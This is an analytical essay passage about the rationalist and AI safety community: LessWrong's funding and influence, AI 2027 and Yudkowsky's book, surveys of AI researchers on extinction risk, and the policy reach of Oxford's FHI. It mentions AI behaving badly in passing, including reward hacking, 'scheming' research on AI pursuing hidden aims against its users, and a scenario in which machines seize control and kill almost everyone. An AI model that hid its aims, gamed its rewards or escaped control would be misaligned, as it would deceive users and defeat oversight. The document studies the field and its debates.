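By staying on the forum, the writers also missed out on contact with other researchers. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has asked researchers outside academia why they avoid its conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. The first answer is worrying because a researcher who hears only from collaborators may never learn that someone in another field solved the problem years ago. Some academics complain that researchers outside academia overlook earlier work in this way.

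Habryka says the forum noticed many things early, including deep learning, the COVID pandemic, cryptocurrency and the failure of many psychology experiments to replicate. He ran a simulated share portfolio, following every investment tip that scored more than 40 points, and made 80% in the first year. He then forgot about some options, which expired worthless and wiped out most of it. He also lists the community's worst calls, among them that neural networks were not promising and that one could ignore politics. The first was a bad mistake for people whose main subject was AI. Habryka picked both lists himself, in hindsight and while asking for money, so they are better evidence of what the forum talked about than of how often it was right.

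### Recruits

Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction in which Harry grows up with a scientist and tries to work out the laws of magic by experiment. Transformer reports that many of today's prominent AI safety researchers credit the story and Yudkowsky's essays with their decision to join the field. A major funder has tried to measure this influence.

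In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people whom its staff and advisers thought especially likely to do valuable work on the long-term future. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose puts Yudkowsky's essays and fiction in the top group of influences, alongside Oxford's FHI, Bostrom's works, Peter Singer's works, student and local groups, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. LessWrong was in a second group, with OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that taught reasoning in workshops.

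The respondents had most often first met these ideas through someone they knew. But Open Philanthropy also found that a somewhat larger share of them had come through LessWrong or the Harry Potter story than in that year's general survey of effective altruists. The funder then divided each organisation's costs by a rough score for its influence on these careers, giving more weight to people whose work it rated highly. Lightcone later published part of the result:

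| Organisation | Approximate cost per point of influence |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a mostly volunteer summer programme for gifted teenagers | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

LessWrong does well in this table partly because its users write without pay. The table also leaves out many organisations, one at its own request. In the 2023 survey, when the funder asked about influences by name, about 45 people put Yudkowsky's writing among their top four and about 40 put the rest of LessWrong there. By then the forum had influence beyond his writing. About 125 chose 80,000 Hours and 90 chose university groups, so the paid and campus-based routes brought in more people overall.

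Rose found in 2020 that rationalist-flavoured organisations and writings drew negative reactions more often than other organisations and writings did, even from people who had stayed involved. Both surveys missed anyone whom LessWrong had put off completely.

The forum's influence on the AI companies is harder to measure and less clearly good. Habryka says ideas from LessWrong clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of five big developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI). Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, posted there early on and credits Yudkowsky for his work on human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, attended a CFAR workshop in 2015, and many of Anthropic's leaders read the forum or write for it. Some of the other links are weak. Habryka includes Elon Musk partly because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* impressed Musk, but Oxford deserves at least as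 much credit for that book as LessWrong does.

Yudkowsky had wanted to warn people about superhuman AI, but some of his readers set out to build it. *Rationalists* (Kleske 2026), a critical primer on the movement, overstates this influence by treating it as the origin story of the leading AI companies, which also needed a great deal of academic computer science and commercial money. Habryka thinks the harm his wider social circle has done is probably comparable to the good, and he isn't sure which is larger.

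The community's own training programmes have since become something like an admissions system. Applications to the MATS fellowship have risen about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. In 2025 MATS rented Lightcone's Berkeley venue for a total of five months.

### Who paid for it

The rationalists have had rich backers almost from the beginning. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave the Singularity Institute more than $1 million over the years and spoke at its annual summit, though he later turned against the movement. Jaan Tallinn's support has lasted longer. His Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money with software that Lightcone helped build. The software lets many advisers judge the same applicants and combines their views, and funders had used it to give away more than $100 million by late 2024.

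Lightcone has spent more of its own money than most blogs could. It bought a hotel property in downtown Berkeley for $16.5 million, renovated it for about $6 million and opened it as Lighthaven, a campus full of small nooks meant to keep conversations to a handful of people. Mortgage interest is $1 million a year. In 2025 Lighthaven took in about $3.2 million from events and cost $3.6 million, while LessWrong and the organisation's other projects cost a further $1.7 million. Habryka estimates that advertising would earn the forum only about $40,000 a year.

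Lightcone lost two of its three big funders within about two years. FTX's charitable fund disappeared along with the exchange, and Lightcone returned about half of what the fund had given it and spent another 15% on lawyers. Tallinn and a related charity advanced $1.7 million for the settlement, and Tallinn's fund has been halving his later gifts to Lightcone until it recovers $1.29 million. His fund also bars advisers from judging their friends' applications, which rules out about half of them when Lightcone applies.

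Lightcone also lost Open Philanthropy's support. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records the funder's grants of $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything except LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. Open Philanthropy was therefore already withdrawing from the rest of Lightcone's work when its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, went further. In June 2024 their foundation, Good Ventures, announced that it would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. It said that working on so many things had stretched its leaders too thin, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It didn't mention rationalists, but Habryka learned that it would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone, or almost any project that involved building up the rationalist community.

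Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation in the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Every unusual grant took energy and goodwill as well as money, because he had to defend it, and he no longer wanted to do this for work he didn't feel strongly about. He also thought some projects hurt the wider movement. For example, research on whether AI systems might have minds could make people think AI safety was about conscious robots turning on their makers. He described himself as coming from the "less is less" school of public relations, and hoped more donors would share the burden of defending such grants.

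Moskovitz also objected to the rationalists' "decoupling norms", the habit of judging a claim without regard to its social meaning or to who else holds it. He wrote that he couldn't decide what norms effective altruists chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it". That month Manifest, a conference for prediction-market enthusiasts at Lighthaven, had attracted criticism over the racist views of some of the people there. Moskovitz seems to have had a longer history of problems in mind, which he never fully set out, so the decision shouldn't be attributed to Manifest alone.

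Habryka replied that the "weird" projects were central to the community that had produced most of the movement's results, and that they had attracted other donors. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, had each given Lightcone $1 million in 2023. Habryka later argued in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast episode co-hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, that Moskovitz's worries about his reputation had severely constrained Open Philanthropy. The hosts called the episode one-sided.

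Rose, who had handled some of the grants, still considered LessWrong strongly positive for AI safety. He also suspected that extra money did less for it than for most grantees, because users supply the content. So the forum lost its largest institutional funder even though the staff who had studied it didn't think it was failing. But a donor who has to defend a grant publicly may reasonably consider drawbacks that a survey of grateful researchers leaves out.

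By December 2025 Lightcone had less than a month's money in the bank. Habryka expected to close Lightcone and sell Lighthaven if he couldn't raise $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 towards a goal of $2 million. Informality had made the forum easy to write for, but its finances were more precarious than those of most university departments.

### Reaching the public

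MIRI spent most of its first two decades trying to persuade researchers, and it turned to the public only after ChatGPT had brought AI to wide public attention. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for *Time* in response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He thought six months was far too short, and he wanted governments to halt all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. At a White House briefing that week, a reporter quoted his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and the press secretary laughed. Traffic on LessWrong spiked that year, fell back in 2024 and reached a new high in 2025. Habryka attributes the spike to ChatGPT, the article and an earlier post by Yudkowsky listing reasons to expect disaster, but there is no good way to separate their effects.

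In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which updates the argument of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for modern AI. Engineers now adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, rather than writing its goals by hand, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals it has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superhuman system made this way would almost certainly have goals other than human welfare, and the means to achieve them. They call for an international ban on building such systems.

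The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, as *Superintelligence* had eleven years earlier. David Shariatmadari in the *Guardian* was impressed by the force of its case, while Stephen Marche in the *New York Times* compared it to a Scientology manual. An author evidently no longer needed an Oxford chair to reach general readers with this argument. But Yudkowsky and Soares were writing for people who had used a chatbot, and they could build on the attention that Bostrom and several famous scientists had already attracted.

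*AI 2027* reached far more people. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, published it online in April 2025 with help from the blogger Scott Alexander, and Lightcone designed the website. The story follows an American company almost month by month as it uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research. Each generation helps build the next, and a race with China discourages everyone from slowing down. The reader then chooses between an ending in which the race continues and the machines kill almost everyone, and one in which the company pauses long enough to regain control.

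According to Habryka, the *AI 2027* website had about 5 million visitors and 10 million page views in 2025, and the two most popular videos about the scenario drew roughly 9 million and 4 million views. His guess that 100 million people read or watched something about it is much less certain. The project cost about $750,000. Habryka compares this with the roughly $100 million that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and writes that he would swap all the centre's public work for the reach of *AI 2027*. His comparison considers only the size of the audience, but a think tank also trains officials and answers their questions, and he concedes that the centre's research on computer chips raised important points for policymakers.

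US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and Habryka knows of many federal officials and advisers who did too. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video of Yudkowsky and others whom he introduced as "some of the leading AI experts". Neither politician seems to have been put off by the lack of a professorship, though Vance and the other officials may have read the forecast without accepting it.

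Not everyone involved accepted it, either. Habryka thought the timelines were too short, though he was writing before the rapid advances of 2026. He called the happier ending "hilariously over-optimistic" and thought some of the forecasting models were too complicated for their own authors to understand. Few think tanks would let a report's designer publish such criticism of it, and readers benefit from seeing it.

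Kokotajlo's credential was his job at OpenAI. He resigned in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly, so journalists could present him as an insider. Jacob Coxon had a similar credential, having spent three years helping to train large models at OpenAI and Anthropic before he quit Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, supposes that most newly worried people heard about the danger through Coxon's resignation letter. Forum writers can gain a public following without academic posts, but several of the most effective messengers owed their standing to having worked at the companies they were warning about.

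### The price of being close-knit

As the community gained attention, its social ties came under scrutiny. Members in the San Francisco Bay Area often work, socialise and live with one another, and many have close friends or partners at the AI companies or at the foundations that fund safety research. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, found that people generally seemed to handle these ties in good faith, but warned that the ties look like conflicts of interest and make it easy to mistake a shared opinion for a fact. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, defended relying on acquaintances. He said that a stranger has to be vetted, and that it is "just so much easier" with someone he already knows. Hiring acquaintances is easier, but it also leaves a field with few people who disagree with it.

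The worst stories concern small groups on the edge of the community. Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, discusses the Zizians, a radical offshoot around a blogger known as Ziz. American prosecutors have charged some of its members with murder. Leslie calls rationalism an admirable project in many ways, but thinks the danger lies in following every chain of reasoning to the end, however strange the conclusion. Duncan accuses the wider community of fostering abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy, and argues that this matters now that its alumni are asking the public to trust them on AI.

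Other critics hardly distinguish the people from the argument. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, presents Yudkowsky's appearance with Sanders as a reason for alarm and treats everyone else in the field as a smokescreen for his circle. This is abuse, and it is irrelevant to whether advanced AI is dangerous. Such an attack would be much harder to write about a professor of computer science who had reached the same conclusion as Yudkowsky. At Oxford, Bostrom had valued this protection from ridicule.

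Rao makes a more serious complaint, that the community is good at putting numbers on its uncertainty but bad at doubting the framework that produces them. Members can lower an estimate from 80% to 60% without asking whether another discipline would have posed the question differently. LessWrong's voting system does little to correct this, because most voters share the framework.

Members make some of these criticisms themselves. Habryka admits to flame wars and tribal behaviour on the forum. His fundraising appeal includes Mikhail Samin's summary of the case against giving him money, and Samin accuses him of putting personal conflicts above shared goals. Kokotajlo, who gave Lightcone $10,000 with his wife, considers its standards of honesty perhaps the highest in the field. But he also thinks the fate of humanity could depend on whether powerful people take AI risk seriously, which could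 in turn depend on whether they associate it with "esteemed professors" such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio or with "nerdy weirdos like many of us here". In that case, he wrote, it might have been better if LessWrong had never existed.

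## How far did other researchers accept the ideas?

Between about 2012 and 2023, AI researchers came to see preventing an AI catastrophe as a respectable research subject, though far fewer came to see catastrophe as the main thing to worry about. Bostrom, Russell and the donors all contributed to the change, but AI was improving quickly throughout, so their share of the credit is hard to measure.

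### From "very fringe" to a popular subject

In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and Vincent Müller, who had helped make FHI's early AI conferences a success, polled experts on when machines might do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the median estimate was a 50% chance of this by 2040–2050. They ran the poll because opinion seemed divided. Some people worried about superintelligent machines, while others ignored the issue or thought it science fiction.

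David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their attitude to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Saphra says AI safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have no trouble finding students for it.

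Stuart Russell's support mattered because many of the sceptics had learned AI from his textbook. He also explained the worry without invoking superintelligence, warning that with an advanced AI system, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Meanwhile, FHI's technical staff were presenting their work at AI conferences, including the 2016 paper on interrupting a learning system.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into a technical agenda. In that paper, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four others described five problems: avoiding side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to; reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the job; supervising a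 system whose work people have no time to check; experimenting safely; and handling unfamiliar conditions. Amodei and Christiano had both advised Open Philanthropy, so the funder's circle and mainstream machine learning already overlapped.

According to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), several thousand AI researchers signed a set of principles for beneficial AI produced at a January 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. Signing such broad principles took little effort, and most signatories went on with their other work. Four years later, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still described AI safety as a "nascent research community". It had regular workshops at the large AI conferences NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, but no conference of its own.

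### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio and Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. LeCun thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced.

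At the end of May, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many of the most notable scientists in AI signed the statement.

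The May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI contained no argument, probability or policy, which is partly why so many people could sign it. Its main effect was probably to let more people raise the subject without embarrassment. Computer scientists who talked about extinction in 2013 were repeating a philosopher's idea, but after the statement they were agreeing with Hinton and Bengio, two of the most eminent people in their field. Both were professors, but their authority came less from their universities than from having been right about neural networks when most of their colleagues were wrong.

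### Four surveys from Berkeley

The best evidence of what ordinary AI researchers think comes from AI Impacts, a small Berkeley research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed them four times since 2016. Grace had ties to FHI and MIRI, and the project grew out of the same circle as LessWrong.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues sent the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. For the third, in October 2023, they wrote to about 20,000 people from six conferences and journals and offered $50 for answering. They kept nearly all the questions the same, so the answers can be compared over time.

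| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

In 2023 the team also asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", giving different respondents one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

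The surveys reached an audience far beyond Berkeley. By Grace's account, the first was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Four of its five authors were affiliated with Oxford's FHI or with Yale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint reporting the 2023 results, had seven authors, only one of them at Oxford and one at the University of Bonn. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* nevertheless presented the survey as the work of AI Impacts and the two universities, so a reader who had never heard of AI Impacts would still have recognised Oxford.

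The survey may not have needed Oxford's name. Grace first published the 2022 edition on AI Impacts' own website, and she says that every edition attracted substantial attention. That year she varied the names and logos on her invitations, using Oxford, FHI, MIRI, AI Impacts or nothing. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, every combination of logos produced a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. Invitations naming Oxford alone did especially well and those naming Oxford with FHI did especially badly, which Grace attributes to chance. She was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time, so she could have missed a modest effect. The surveys' authority may have come mostly from the respondents, who had all published at leading venues.

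### What does the 5% mean?

Headlines in January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The title of Scientific American's article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, sums up the backlash.

About 85% of the researchers invited did not take part, and one worry was that frightened researchers had been more likely to respond. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano showed how this could distort the results. For example, if researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad were three times as likely to respond as the others, a true share of about 20% would appear as about 40% in the survey.

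Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that few people left on reaching the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or not at all about the subject had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. This is a good defence of the median, but a weaker defence of the share who gave 10% or more, which was the figure in Christiano's example.

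It is harder to tell whether 5% expresses a considered belief. In another team's study, members of the public gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues admit in the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that small changes of wording also affected their respondents' answers. The researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. They also disagreed widely on many questions, which, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, limits how many of them can be close to the truth.

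O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, a team at University College London, objected to treating researchers as oracles. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Just 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all more common answers. The team concluded that researchers see AI as a fairly "normal" technology, and called the result a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers.

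The London survey's response rate was even lower. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but this matches the share of people who started the questionnaire. The responses they analysed amount to 4.3% of those invited. They also asked for a single greatest worry, and someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

The two surveys therefore conflict much less than their headlines suggest. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various dangers deserved, false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme". More than half also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. *Katja Grace*, a 2024 TIME profile, overstated the agreement by saying that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise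 AI safety, when the figure was 70%.

The latest edition is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 1,198 more respondents. The researchers answered in 2024, before the past year's rapid advances.

### Which causes mattered most?

Support for giving safety research more priority rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. Grace's team finished the 2022 survey that August, months before ChatGPT and the extinction statement, so neither could have caused that rise. In the next survey, which came after both, support was only two points higher, and the average probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome had fallen from 14% to 9%. Hinton and Bengio may have changed what researchers felt able to say in public,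 but they don't seem to have made the typical researcher more pessimistic.

This evidence is limited because only 167 people answered the question about priorities in 2016 and 263 in 2022, and the question covered research on any risk from AI, including ordinary ones. But respondents were comparing the ideal amount of safety research with the current amount, which had grown by 2022, so wanting more was a stronger position then than it had been in 2016.

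In 2023, 54% of respondents rated the problem in Russell's version of the argument as very important or among the most important in the field, and the ratings had risen since 2016. But most didn't think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

Those six years also saw the first large grants, Russell's Berkeley centre, the conference workshops and a great improvement in language models, and no survey can separate their effects. Grant money seems a poor guide to which topics researchers took up. *A genealogy of AI safety* compares grants with publications and finds that they rarely rose together. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. But AI companies funded much of that research, and the salaries they paid wouldn't appear as grants.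 Progress in AI also gave interpretability researchers powerful new models to experiment on.

Researchers' familiarity with the arguments may also affect whether they accept them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the arguments may persuade people, but it is at least as likely that people who are already worried read more of them.

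### Safety and ethics

AI safety entered computer science alongside AI ethics, another young field, and researchers in the two fields often quarrel. AI ethics researchers study the harm that AI systems already do, such as discrimination against women by a hiring program. Many of them accuse safety researchers of drawing money and attention away from real victims towards speculative disasters. Some safety researchers answer that demands for "justice" are too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

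Roytburg and Miller measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the main venues for machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. They searched these for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 had only safety terms, 2,959 had only ethics terms, and 609 had both. By this count, AI safety papers are about as common as AI ethics papers at these peer-reviewed conferences, though much of the safety work has no connection to extinction.

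Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 researchers with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected only 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher. When they randomly reassigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels within the same network, that share rose to 21.5%, so the real camps are further apart than chance would produce.

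For their best-known finding, Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each pair of researchers from opposite camps. The 1% of authors with the most links, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of these chains. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would collapse without them.

| Share of shortest paths between the camps | Through the top 1% of authors | Through the top 5% |
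|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Same network, labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Links rewired at random | 38.3% | 77.0% |

When the "safety" and "ethics" labels were shuffled at random, the top 1% of authors still carried 52.9% of the paths, because prolific authors connect researchers across the network. The actual split between the camps adds only about five points. Roytburg and Miller also report that the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors, but the same happened in both random versions.

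The separation is real, but half of the 4,564 authors counted as mixed because their papers contained terms from both lists. The papers were also less divided than the authors, with 71.2% of the links between papers staying within one category. Co-authorship data doesn't show who reads whose work. The study also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out preprints and everything on LessWrong, where the safety researchers with the least contact with academia are most likely to publish.

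Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at papers' subject matter instead of their co-authors. They took all 1,770 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the websites of 35 organisations, including FHI and MIRI, and several individuals. They sorted the titles and abstracts with topic-modelling software and also coded them by hand.

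Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harm that were already observable, and safety papers with anticipating what more capable systems might do. Papers in both fields raised concerns about transparency, irreproducible results and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think researchers should collaborate on these shared problems rather than attack the other side, ignore it, or attend the same conferences but sit in separate sessions. Their advice is sensible, but "transparency" can mean very different things in two abstracts. An ethics researcher may want a bank to explain why it refused a loan, while a safety researcher wants to know whether a model is hiding its goals.

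The boundary between the fields depends partly on who draws it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. This definition would include research on biased hiring programs, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that it conflicts with how many AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field.

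### An epistemic community

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnographic study of the people on the safety side, "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety". They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, where Ahmed presented the work in progress, lists the four sites they studied:

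- Web forums and career advice, which bring people in and direct them to jobs.
- AI forecasting, which puts numbers on when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do.
- AI safety research itself.
- Prize competitions, which reward people for working on the community's questions.

Ahmed and colleagues think these activities reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models, then spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. By then the student's friends, moral outlook, career and sources of information all come from one community. As members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they take the community's assumptions with them. The AI Impacts surveys fit this account well. Grace, a member of the community, chose the questions, the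 community's donors paid for the surveys, and the answers reached the public as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

This explains how the ideas spread, but true ideas could spread in the same way. Physicists also share values, train their own successors and cite their friends. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the AI ethics community in similar depth, so they can't establish that AI safety is unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest a small difference at most: 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. AI safety is more unusual in how many of its researchers share funders, homes and moral convictions as well as a subject.

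*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct in response to Ahmed and colleagues, who had noted how heavily the community relies on trust and reputation. Researchers would have to publish their materials, document their methods and disclose the results of attempts to break their own systems, so that a stranger could check their claims. The code would let the community stay close-knit, but nobody has the power to enforce it.

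### Are journals too slow?

Critics say that such a close-knit community needs outside referees more than most. One group of researchers, quoted in Transformer, makes this argument about research on "scheming", in which an AI system seems to pursue hidden aims against its users. They compare it with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when scientists who badly wanted a result read too much into the animals' behaviour. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors, all from a community that already expects dangerous AI. The critics want stronger evidence because they take the risk seriously themselves.

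Academics complain that earlier work gets overlooked, as when newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" known methods. A competent referee would also catch some of these omissions.

Many safety researchers reply that they can't wait for peer review. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, describes the outlook of someone who expects human-level AI within two years: "We can't be standing around writing." Adam Gleave of FAR.AI adds that people have usually seen an important paper on Twitter by the time it reaches a conference. The reviews may not be worth waiting for either, because reviewing is unpaid and tedious, and enough reviewers now have ChatGPT do it that ICML has condemned the practice in its ethics rules.

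Grace's 2023 survey supports the complaint that journals are slow. She posted the results in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published them in October 2025 with the same headline figures. By then the press had been quoting the 5% figure for 21 months. But journals aren't the only cause of delay. That October, Grace was still promising the results of the 2024 survey "soon", though no journal was holding them up.

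The argument from speed justifies posting work before peer review, but not skipping review altogether. Most machine-learning researchers post a preprint and then submit it to a conference, and Grace similarly posted a preprint before submitting to a journal. A researcher who expects the world to change within two years may think even this takes too long, but readers who don't share that forecast have no reason to accept lower standards because of it.

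The field also loses some public trust when its researchers skip peer review. In a Pew Research Center survey that Transformer cites, the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. Scientists have that confidence partly because of slow practices such as peer review and years of training, so a researcher who publishes only on a forum can't easily claim it.

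Researchers at AI companies face a different kind of review, by employers with a commercial interest that academic referees wouldn't have, though referees would be slower. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff went through papers before publication. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was correct. Another former OpenAI researcher said claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers.

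## How did these ideas reach governments?

People from FHI were advising officials about AI catastrophe while most AI researchers still considered the subject fringe. They testified to parliaments, wrote for official reports and went on loan to government departments, and some later took government jobs. American donors paid for think tanks and congressional staff, and in 2026 AI companies and their employees spent tens of millions of dollars on elections. Much of this access is on record, but it is harder to show that it changed a law or a decision, because officials seldom say whose advice they followed and other people were usually asking for the same thing.

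### Witnesses and official reports

Sandberg names eight FHI researchers whom the British Parliament invited to speak, including Bostrom, Ord and Dafoe. Dafoe also addressed the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. A committee of MPs chooses its witnesses, questions them and publishes recommendations, which the government has to answer but can reject. An Oxford post probably helps a witness get invited, because the committee doesn't have to justify choosing someone from Oxford.

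In January 2023 Michael Cohen, an Oxford doctoral student on Sandberg's list, told the House of Commons science committee that superhuman AI could kill everyone. In August the committee published an interim report on twelve challenges for AI policy, the last of which was the "existential" challenge. By then Hinton had left Google and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction, so Cohen's testimony was at most one of several influences on the report. No law followed from the inclusion of the existential challenge.

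FHI's researchers also wrote for governments. In 2014 Ord and Nick Beckstead contributed a chapter on existential risk from new technologies to the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. In 2017 a joint project of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism produced a report on existential risk and diplomacy, after a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry. Civil servants could now raise the subject in meetings more safely, because they could cite a government publication instead of a philosopher.

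In 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published the best-known British report, "Future Proof". Its eleven authors included Ord and several of his FHI colleagues. The report called for the government to prepare for extreme risks, including engineered pandemics and advanced AI, and proposed a chief risk officer and more technical AI expertise in Whitehall. The Paymaster General, a minister, mentioned it favourably in a speech.

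In September 2021 the government published a national AI strategy in which it promised to take "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Campos and Schiff argue that MIRI and FHI had a lasting effect on AI policy through concepts such as "alignment", and the strategy's use of "non-aligned" is a good example. But the strategy attached no rule to the phrase, so the wording alone doesn't show that the government had adopted the priorities of the community it came from.

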